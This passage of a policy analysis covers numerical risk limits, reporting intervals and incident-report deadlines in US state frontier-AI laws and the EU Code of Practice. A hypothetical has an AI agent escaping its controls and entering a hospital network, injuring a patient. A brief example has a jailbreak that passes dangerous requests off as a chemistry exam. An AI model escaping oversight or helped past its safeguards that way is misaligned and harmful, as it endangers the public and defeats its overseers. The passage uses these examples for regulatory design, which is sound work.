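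The period and the limit have to change together. A limit of 1 in 1,000 over ten years corresponds to about 1 in 10,000 a year. If a drafter shortens the period to one year and leaves the limit at 1 in 1,000, the law permits ten times as much risk per year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI because it fits the business cycle, but note that a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon. If the assessment counts only harm that occurs within the 12 months, it leaves out that weapon.

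The total risk a law allows also depends on how many dangers each limit covers. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the earlier total of 90. If an AI law set separate limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, lawmakers would need to add them to find the total risk allowed.

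Other industries offer less help in choosing the level. Koessler and colleagues surveyed limits across industries and countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, so a drafter could defend almost any figure in that range by citing a precedent.

A legal limit could also cover either all the risk or only what the new model adds. Counting only the added risk seems fair where the danger already existed, as with cybercrime. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers compare their models with different baselines, and a baseline that includes competitors' models rises as they release more. Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and each new model adds 1 in 20,000 to the risk from those already on the market. Every release passes, and after ten of them the public faces an extra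 annual risk of 1 in 2,000. A baseline fixed at a stated date would prevent this.

Developers have barely begun to use numerical limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. That framework mentions harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. The EU Code requires signatories to estimate both probability and severity, but Samwald and colleagues allow the estimate to be a word such as "moderate". Even their example of a numerical format has no unit of time. It pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

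*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at a shared numerical measure of risk. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average harm from a success. Using invented figures, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2 per cent success rate and $5 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $100 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm rises to $300 million a year, of which $200 million is due to AI. The paper then adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model.

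For cybercrime, they estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and left out any benefit from AI to defenders. They acknowledge these limits, and the only conclusion about release that they defend strongly is that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year.

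Even an exact estimate would not show a catastrophic risk under the state laws. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their $1 billion benchmark is a yearly total, while California's SB 53 requires $1 billion from a single incident. Nearly three-quarters of their $68 billion estimate comes from phishing and other common crimes that individually cost far less. Their benchmark can also miss a catastrophic risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of one attack that destroys $100 billion of property has an expected harm of $100 million a year, well below the benchmark. Applying a law about catastrophes requires the probability of a very large event, which an average over all events can hide.

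### Why waiting cannot confirm a small number

If a developer claims that its model has an annual hazard of at most 1 in 10,000, how strongly would several years without a catastrophe support that claim?

If the annual hazard is p, the chance of seeing no event in n years is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the highest p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no event. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 10 years without an event, the rule gives an upper bound of 30 per cent, and the exact answer is 26 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 per model per year would require about 30,000 model-years without an event, which would take 600 years with 50 frontier models in use at once.

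The calculation also wrongly assumes that conditions stay constant and that each model-year is an independent trial. A 2027 model with new software around it differs from a 2025 model, and one criminal group may try all 50 models in the same month. The figure of 30,000 therefore understates the problem.

Aircraft makers have the same problem, since confirming a rate of 1 in a billion per flight-hour by observation would take 3 billion hours. They test parts instead. If a device fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only when two such devices fail in the same hour, the chance of a crash in any given hour is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent. Engineers can confirm the device's failure rate on a test bench, but they must also look for anything that could disable both devices at once, such as a fire or a shared power supply.

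An AI developer can try this with its safeguards. Suppose it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a separate filter, and each stops 99 per cent of them. If the two fail independently, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But a user who disguises a request as a chemistry exam may get past both with the same trick, and in the worst case 1 in 100 gets through. The developer cannot tell which figure is more accurate without testing the safeguards together against people trying to beat them.

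The NRC divides uncertainty into three types. Engineers may have the wrong value for a failure rate, use the wrong model of how an accident unfolds, or leave something out altogether. The commission considers the size of the uncertainty from omissions difficult or impossible to determine, and one of its remedies is to apply a stricter limit. For AI, omissions are probably the largest of the three, because nobody has seen the kind of accident the laws cover.

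### What developers measure instead

Since nobody can measure the hazard directly, developers and regulators use things they can measure.

**Capability thresholds** are the most common substitute for a probability of catastrophe, and the EU Code builds its risk tiers on them. The August 2025 text of *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, by the AI testing organisation METR, contains a typical one. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR offers this threshold as an illustration and does not recommend it. A tester can check such a threshold within weeks, but nobody can check a probability of catastrophe that quickly. Many thresholds are vaguer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies the right concern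 but does not specify a point at which a regulator could act.

A precise threshold still leaves out how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the model and how well their targets defend themselves. It can also make the model's ability seem less reliable than it is in practice. With a 50 per cent success rate, an attacker who can make five independent attempts succeeds at least once 97 per cent of the time.

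The test results are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. Performance also rose by up to 59 per cent when testers let models process ten times as much text, and had not levelled off. A threshold therefore has to specify how much computing the test allows, although an attacker can use more.

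Small samples are even less informative when a model fails every time. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues list its chance of success as below 5 per cent. But ten failures can rule out only rates above about 26 per cent, the same figure as for ten quiet years. Anterola and colleagues also propose that extra safeguards should apply once the lower end of the statistical range for full completions is above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, but with the method they chose, a single success always lifts the lower end above zero.

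For biology, they found the evidence too thin to propose a numerical threshold. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, perhaps enhance it, prepare it, release it and avoid detection. Most existing tests measure the knowledge needed for planning and for parts of the laboratory work. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with preparing or releasing the agent, the steps where the potential consequences are greatest.

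**Security levels** describe the attackers that a developer's defences should withstand. In the same example, METR pairs the hacking tier with "SL3", a level from RAND that should prevent most malicious attackers from stealing the model's parameters. An auditor can check whether the required controls exist. But the level does not give the chance of a theft in a particular year, which also depends on who is trying. Even perfect security would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, or the model from acting against its developer's instructions.

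**Near misses** are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Under the EU Code, a near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk is a reason to reassess the whole framework early. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide data sooner. But estimating the hazard from them requires knowing what share would end in catastrophe. With ten near misses a year, the hazard is about 1 per cent a year if the share is one in 1,000 and about 0.01 per cent if it is one in 100,000. Nobody knows the share for AI. The count also rises when a company improves its monitoring, so a regulator that treats a rising count as proof of rising danger will encourage companies to monitor less carefully.

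**Scored forecasts** work well for events that happen often enough to show whether the forecaster is accurate. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 20 per cent forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over a few years, these scores can show whether a developer predicts its own capability tiers accurately, but they are almost useless for rare catastrophes. If no catastrophe occurs this year, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 receive scores that differ by about one millionth.

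In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, spent months discussing the reasons for their forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent. Spread evenly over the 78 years, these are annual risks of roughly 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000. A legal limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would fall between them. Both groups also thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2 per cent and the experts at about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, but one result in mathematics cannot show which group is right about extinction.

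**Expert elicitation** is a more structured way of asking people for estimates. Typically each expert gives an estimate alone, reads the others' reasons and then revises it. Koessler and colleagues suggest a variation in which different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person can steer the final figure towards the one the company wants. This is a sensible precaution because a numerical limit gives a developer a strong reason to produce low estimates.

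The method of combining experts' estimates can matter more than the estimates themselves. If nine experts put the annual hazard at 1 in 10,000 and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10,000, but the mean is about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. A developer free to choose the method afterwards could pick whichever one meets the limit. The NRC specifies the mean for its own comparisons, and an AI law with a numerical limit should specify a method too.

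All five substitutes can help a regulator decide when a developer must take more care, and the regulator can combine them. But none of them yields an annual hazard to check against a limit of 1 in 10,000. A legislature that sets such a limit should treat it as a guideline, as the nuclear and aviation regulators do. This does not settle whether any of these measurements could prove a breach in court.

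### Discounting money and deaths

A developer or regulator that has estimated a distant harm must still decide how much weight to give it today. Economists usually discount future money, reducing its value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate r, a loss of L in T years has a present value of L / (1 + r)^T. A $1 billion loss 50 years away is worth about $228 million today at 3 per cent and $34 million at 7 per cent. The higher rate would justify spending only about a seventh as much to prevent the same loss.

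US federal agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version uses 3 per cent, which approximates what savers earn on government bonds, and 7 per cent, which approximates what private investment earns before tax. The Biden administration issued a new version in November 2023 with a main rate of 2 per cent. At that rate, the $1 billion would be worth about $372 million. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version, which also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. The circular does not bind state legislatures, and the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not mention discounting.

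Discounting future money makes sense because a dollar invested now grows and because, if people are richer in 50 years, an extra dollar will matter less to them. Neither reason applies directly to deaths. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 50 deaths that occur 50 years from now count the same as about 11 deaths today, and at 7 per cent they count the same as fewer than 2. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that giving less weight to later enjoyments merely because they are later was "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers have since agreed.

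The best argument for discounting future lives is consistency. Suppose $1 million saves one life today. Invested at 3 per cent, the same money would double in about 24 years and could then save two. A government that discounts money but counts all lives equally should always wait, because waiting always saves more people, and so it would never save anyone. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes this paradox, which is why the 2003 circular tells agencies to discount future health effects as well.

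This reply is weaker for AI than for road safety. It works only if the government would invest the money and could still save lives later at the same price. But some chances to prevent harm disappear. For example, a developer can no longer delay the release of a model's parameters once it has published them. If prevention is cheap only now, waiting won't save two lives later, so the paradox does not arise.

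Even people who think that all lives count equally can defend some discounting of deaths, because humanity might not survive to experience the harm. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this reason, far below a discount rate of 3 per cent. The Stern rate is in effect an annual probability of extinction, and over 100 years it adds up to about 9.5 per cent.

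The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the right discount rate justifies using a lower one over long periods. If 3 and 7 per cent are equally likely to be correct, the average present value of a $1 billion loss 50 years away is $131 million. This corresponds to a single rate of about 4.1 per cent, below the midpoint of 5. Over 100 years the equivalent rate falls to about 3.7 per cent, because the present value at 7 per cent is close to zero and nearly all of the average comes from the value at 3 per cent.

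The dispute over discount rates matters less for a duty to assess catastrophic risk than for a cost-benefit analysis, provided that the drafter keeps discounting out of the definition. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a $1 billion loss in 2076 is a $228 million loss today and therefore below the legal threshold. The law should state that its thresholds apply to the harm at the time it occurs. It should also require developers to report deaths separately from financial losses, with the years in which they might occur, so that a regulator who prefers a different rate can apply it to the same figures.

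## Setting the interval between regular reports

An estimate of annual hazard goes out of date as models, safeguards and attackers change, so a law must also specify when the developer has to send a new one. Under the three state laws and the EU Code, some reports are due on fixed dates and others when a developer releases or changes a model.

### The intervals in the four regimes

| Regular duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
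|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the state office accepts | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule; unclear whether the agency must agree to it | No separate summary |
| Review of the safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year, after the framework duty starts in 2028 | Every 12 months after a model reaches the market, or sooner on stated grounds |
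| Report on a model at release | Before or at the release of each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same | By the time the model reaches the market |
| Later reports on the same model | Only if the developer substantially modifies it | Same | Same | When the case for accepting its risks has materially weakened, and at least every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Independent audit of compliance | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit |
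| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Every 2 years, or sooner after a change | Every year, or sooner after a change | None |

The two-year renewal also appears in the codified version of the law, New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The renewal keeps a register of companies up to date and contains nothing about risk.

In the three states, only large developers have regular reports to file. Smaller frontier developers report only releases and critical safety incidents.

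New York's statute requires a developer to review its framework each year but to update it only "as appropriate". This is a weaker duty than some summaries suggest. Pozza and colleagues, for example, write that frameworks "must be updated annually". A developer could comply by reviewing its framework every year and finding nothing to change. It must publish something only if it makes a material modification, so an outsider who sees an unchanged framework cannot tell whether the developer reviewed it.

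Illinois's yearly audit requirement also allows for delay. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a large developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the audit report, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Read literally, the Act would allow a developer to hire its auditor in December 2028 and receive the report well into 2029.

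California once planned yearly audits too. They would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a July committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025).

### A summary of "any assessment"

California's three-monthly summary is the most frequent regular report in the table. The California Legislature requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models in-house. The Act does not set a due date for the first summary or define the period each one covers.

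The word "any" probably means that the developer must summarise the assessments it has made but need not make a new one each quarter. A developer that assessed nothing between April and June would then have nothing to summarise in July. The neighbouring provision on frameworks supports this reading. It requires developers to carry out a review "at least once per year", so the drafters could have explicitly required new assessments too.

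The stricter reading has some support. A three-month schedule would be an odd choice if the Legislature expected developers to assess internal use only occasionally. The developer must also describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, and it must comply with that framework. If the framework calls for quarterly assessments, the developer has to carry them out. But the developer writes the framework and can amend it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

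Law firms and legal publishers have described the duty in both ways. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a duty to report "a risk assessment" every three months among the Act's main obligations. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also treats the summary as a standing quarterly filing and advises company lawyers to put the submissions in their calendars. Davis Polk (2025) keeps closer to the statute, referring to summaries of "any" assessments. A cautious company will probably file every quarter, because a short summary costs less than a dispute with the state, but a regulator cannot count on every company being cautious.

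This uncertainty is a problem for models used internally. The transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company never requires one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that AI may fully automate AI research and cause an "intelligence explosion". A company that reached that point would be using its most important models internally, possibly long before it sold them. The quarterly summary might be the only regular report the state received on those models.

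The public cannot notice a missing summary either. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for models in internal use, but later amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Agencies in New York and Illinois must produce yearly reports, starting in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. These reports may include any information on model safety that the agency considers relevant, so the public might learn something from the summaries once a year.

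A drafter could close most of the gap by adding one sentence: "If the developer has made no new assessment since its last summary, it shall say so and explain why the last assessment is still accurate." The company would then have to review its last assessment every three months, and the regulator would know that any quarter without a new assessment was deliberate.

### Who decides what schedule is reasonable

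California's three-month interval is a default. A developer can replace it with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, without needing the office's agreement. The Act does not define "reasonable" or set a maximum interval. A developer could propose sending a summary every six months, for each new model it uses internally, or even once a year.

If the state thought a schedule unreasonable, the Attorney General could presumably seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to send a required document. A court would then have to decide how frequent the reports should be, and the case might easily take longer than the interval in dispute.

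The New York State Senate's bill also allows another reasonable schedule, but the developer must request it and it must be "agreed upon by the office". Pozza and colleagues mention only the three-month interval, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces the whole provision. If the office refuses, the three-month interval presumably continues to apply, so the developer has a reason to make a good case. The office could also bargain, for example by accepting six months from a developer that promised an extra summary whenever it started using a more capable model internally.

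In Illinois, it is unclear whether the agency must agree to the developer's reporting schedule. As in California, the developer "specifies" the schedule, and it communicates this in writing "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". New York's version has a comma after "as appropriate", which makes it fairly clear that the office must agree to the schedule. Without that comma, the Illinois agency may have to agree only to the updates. A developer that wants to be safe will ask the agency before choosing an interval other than three months.

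The Illinois summaries probably start on 1 January 2027, because the provision has no start date of its own. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) also says that most of the Act's provisions take effect in a first wave on that date.

From January the same few companies will therefore owe similar summaries to three states. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers work out how to combine their compliance programmes before the later Illinois duties begin. The easiest way to combine the summaries is to use one schedule everywhere. New York's office is the only one of the three that clearly has to approve the schedule, so the one it accepts may be used in all three states.

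### How much changes between reports

One way to judge whether three, six or twelve months is reasonable is to consider how much the technology changes in that time. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that one participant in the Illinois debate claimed model capabilities double every four months. There is no unit for capabilities in general, but researchers do measure something narrower.

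METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so estimates for the newest models are rough.

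If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

At the four-month doubling rate, a developer that reviews its framework once a year may find that its models handle tasks eight times as long as at the last review. A framework written for models that can work alone for an hour would then apply to models that can work alone for a full working day.

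Reports are also out of date when they arrive. If a developer needs a month to test a model and write up the results, a regulator that receives quarterly reports will have figures up to four months old by the time the next report arrives. In that time, the length of task that AI models can complete may have doubled. With yearly reports, the figures will be up to 13 months old, and the length may have grown more than ninefold.

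More frequent reports do not always inform the regulator sooner, though. Suppose a framework calls for stricter security once a model can complete eight-hour tasks, and the developer's best model can complete four-hour tasks when it reports on 1 January. If that task length doubles every four months, the developer reaches the eight-hour threshold around 1 May. The regulator finds out on 1 July whether the developer reports every three months or every six. With yearly reports, it would find out the following January, eight months after the developer reached the threshold.

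The calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly test results become outdated. It can't justify choosing three months over four, but it makes a yearly schedule for internal-use summaries hard to defend as reasonable. It doesn't measure risk. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous, for the same reasons that a capability threshold is not a probability of harm. A small improvement could matter a great deal if it supplied the one step that a group planning a biological attack had been unable to manage.

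### Fixed dates and triggers

The smooth growth in the table is also a simplification. A developer's capabilities usually jump when it finishes training a model or gives an existing one new tools. A report due on a fixed date may come just before a jump and miss it, or come when little has changed and repeat the last report. The alternative is a trigger, an event that makes a report or an assessment due regardless of the date.

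Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a convenient trigger because developers plan and record it. A law could require an assessment each time a developer trains a model with four times the compute of the last one it assessed. But developers can also make models more capable without extra training compute, by improving the training method or by letting a finished model do more computing each time someone uses it.

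A trigger based on the stage of development, such as the end of the main training run or the first internal use, catches risks before release. But everybody must agree on where one stage ends, which is difficult when a company trains its models more or less continuously. A trigger based on access is easier to identify. The developer might owe a report when it first lets outsiders use a model, when it opens the model to the public, and before it publishes the parameters. But these reports would come too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company before outsiders have access.

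All triggers share an enforcement problem. If a report is due whenever a model becomes materially more capable and none arrives, the regulator cannot tell whether nothing changed or whether the developer missed the change or chose not to report it. With a fixed due date, the regulator knows the next day that a report is late. The transparency report in the state laws has a version of this problem. A new report is due when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial.

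The EU Code (Samwald et al.) uses both. It asks for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A developer can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or "affordances", roughly the tools and permissions a model has. The developer must describe and justify its choice in its framework. Poor results can lead to a wider or full assessment.

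Measure 7.6 combines triggers and dates for updating the report on each model. A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Examples include new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a near miss involving the model or a similar one, including a competitor's. If the signatory is changing the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before it puts the changed model on the market. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time".

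If the model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must also update the report at least every six months. This duty is stronger than California's quarterly summary, although the interval is twice as long, because each update requires a full assessment. The developer must identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are still acceptable. It can reuse only the parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

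The Code excuses a developer from the six-monthly update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk, under a test in the Code's appendix.

These exceptions avoid unnecessary paperwork, but they also weaken the fixed date. Suppose a model stays the same, but outsiders publish a reliable way to bypass the safeguards of similar models. If the developer considers all three features unchanged, it owes no six-monthly update. It would still have to update an assessment that had become materially inaccurate, but only if it had noticed the inaccuracy, and a fixed date is most useful when the developer has not noticed.

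A developer that releases a more capable model every five months might never file a six-monthly update, if each release pushes the previous model out of the developer's most capable group. The older model may still have more users than the new one.

Suppose a company bound by both regimes releases a model on 1 March 2027, gives it new tools on 1 June and has a near miss in October. Under the Code, it reports on the model by 1 March and completes an update before the tools go live. The near miss is grounds for another update within a reasonable time. Without the near miss, the next six-monthly update would be due by 1 December. The company assesses its whole framework by 1 March 2028, or earlier if the near miss probably means a risk is unacceptable.

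In California, the company publishes a transparency report on 1 March. It publishes another in June only if the new tools count as a substantial modification under its own framework. It must report the near miss only if the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, which has its own deadline. The quarterly summaries continue, but they cover only the company's internal use of its models. If a legislature wanted Californians to hear about the model again after its release, it would need to add a duty like Measure 7.6.

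### The schedules developers choose

Developers have said little in public about how often they will report. If they use a different schedule for the summaries, the state laws require them to notify the authorities of it but don't require them to publish it.

Anthropic did not give an interval for regular reports when it announced its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It described the threats the framework covers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also mentioned that it publishes "system cards", detailed reports on capabilities and safety tests, when it launches new models.

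In the same announcement, Anthropic summarised its proposal for a federal law, under which developers would publish a system card when they deployed a model and update it if they substantially modified the model. The main points it listed did not include reports at fixed dates. A company is likely to prefer reports that coincide with product launches, when it is writing a system card anyway. Under such a law, a developer would have no regular duty to report on a model it kept for itself.

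Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, and in February 2026 rewrote it around publications called Risk Reports. The state can probably enforce a reporting interval in the compliance framework, which SB 53 makes binding. An interval found only in the voluntary policy is harder to enforce, although the company still must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

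### What short and long intervals cost

The usual argument for longer intervals is that regulators who receive too many reports may stop reading them carefully. The workload under the current state laws looks manageable. Suppose ten large developers each send a state four summaries a year, and an analyst needs ten working days to read one, ask questions and check the answers. The 40 summaries would take 400 working days, or slightly less than two full-time analysts. Monthly summaries would take between five and six. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so finding analysts who understand the summaries may be harder there than paying them.

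Repetition is probably a greater danger than volume. If a developer reports for seven quarters that nothing important has changed, its staff will start copying the last summary and the regulator's staff will start skimming. They may do the same with the eighth summary, even though something has changed. The EU Code requires each updated report to include a list of what changed and why, with a version number and a date. The states could adopt this simple remedy for their summaries, so that regulators can read the changes first.

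Frequent reports also take time from the people who test models, since they often have to write or check the reports. A testing team that spends three weeks of every quarter preparing a summary loses almost a quarter of its year. This is a stronger reason to keep frequent reports short than to make them rare, because a company that tests its models continuously should already have most of the contents.

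Long intervals leave regulators and legislators with old information. The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early and leave people unprotected if it waits. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about the risks. A legislature that returns to the subject after two years would have eight summaries from each developer under a quarterly schedule but only two under a yearly one, and it is hard to see a trend in two. Companies are also harder to compare if each picks its own reasonable schedule, because one company's figures may be from January and another's from September. A common reporting date would fix this with almost no added burden.

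The simplest improvement for the states would be to separate the short, frequent report from the thorough one. Every three months, a large developer would send a page or two listing new models in internal use, changes to safeguards and any assessments it had made, or saying there were none. It would carry out a full assessment every six months, and before any large increase in training compute, a model's permissions or the number of people with access to it. The legislature could let the regulator approve a longer interval for a developer whose models had not changed, as New York does for its summaries, but should set a maximum of perhaps a year.

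California may soon revisit the question. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements for developers. Until the Legislature acts on them, a large developer in California can still choose its own reasonable schedule for the summaries.

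## Setting deadlines that start with an event

A quarterly summary is too slow for an emergency, so all four regimes also require developers to report certain events within hours or days. To write such a deadline, a drafter has to define the event, choose when the time starts, and set the length. The definition and the starting point usually matter more than the length. A 72-hour deadline produces no report if the event falls outside the definition. If the 72 hours start only when the company finishes investigating, the report may arrive later than under a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery.

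### From 24 hours to 15 days

| Regime | Event | Time starts when the developer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
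| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovers that risk | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Same | 15 days |

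Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compares California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour deadline and notes that New York's depends on "reasonable belief". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same standard in the Illinois Act. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a company bound by all three states' laws will probably follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere.

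The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

The EU Code gives a developer two days to report damage to a power grid but ten to report a death, and its recitals do not explain why. A likely reason is that an attack on infrastructure can spread while the authorities wait, whereas it may take a week to find out whether a model was involved in a death.

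The Code also requires more than one report. Under the measures that Samwald and colleagues drafted, the initial report covers the dates, the harm, the model involved, the chain of events and the developer's response. The signatory must note anything it doesn't yet know. It can leave the analysis of root causes for an intermediate report, due at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, or for the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The 60 days therefore start when the signatory has taken those steps, and a signatory that delays them has to keep filing every four weeks. In the three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" send an amended one, but no second report is required.

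### What starts the time

A deadline could run from the moment an event occurs. A regulator can often establish that date afterwards, and the developer cannot change it. But the developer might miss the deadline before it knew about the event, which is presumably why none of the four regimes uses this starting point.

California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident, a term the statute does not define. Suppose that on 1 March a developer's monitoring software records one of the developer's agents (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) escaping its controls and entering a hospital's network. An engineer reads the alert on 3 March. On 12 March the security team learns that the intrusion injured a patient, and on 26 March the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident. The report is due on 16 March, 18 March, 27 March or 10 April,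 depending on which of these events counts as the discovery.

A court would probably not postpone the date of discovery until the lawyers had finished their review, because the Act requires courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes, and its findings call for authorities to be "promptly informed". The date of the alert may be too early, because nobody yet knew of the injury that makes the event reportable. The most likely date of discovery is therefore 12 March, but a developer could defend a later one.

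Reasonable belief is a better test because it depends on the facts a company has, not on the conclusion it draws from them. In the example, Illinois's 72 hours would run from 12 to 15 March, even if nobody at the company had yet called it a "critical safety incident". The test's result can still be disputed when one employee knows about the intrusion and another knows about the injury.

A determination is the weakest starting moment, since the company decides when to make it. New York's original bill started the 72-hour period when a developer learned of a safety incident or of facts supporting a reasonable belief in one, according to National Law Review. When the governor signed the bill, she announced in a memo that the period would run from a determination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo.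 The final text, which Pozza and colleagues quote, contains both tests, joined by "or".

The text does not say "whichever is earlier". The sensible reading is that the earlier moment counts, because the reasonable-belief test would otherwise have no effect. But a developer could argue that it may choose either moment. In the hospital example, it would then report on 29 March, two days after the most likely date under California's law, even though New York's period is a fifth as long. Illinois avoided the problem by leaving out "determination".

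The EU Code's periods start when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The duty also applies if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. A signatory that learns of a blackout has no deadline until it has some reason to connect the blackout with its model.

### Warnings that fall outside the definition

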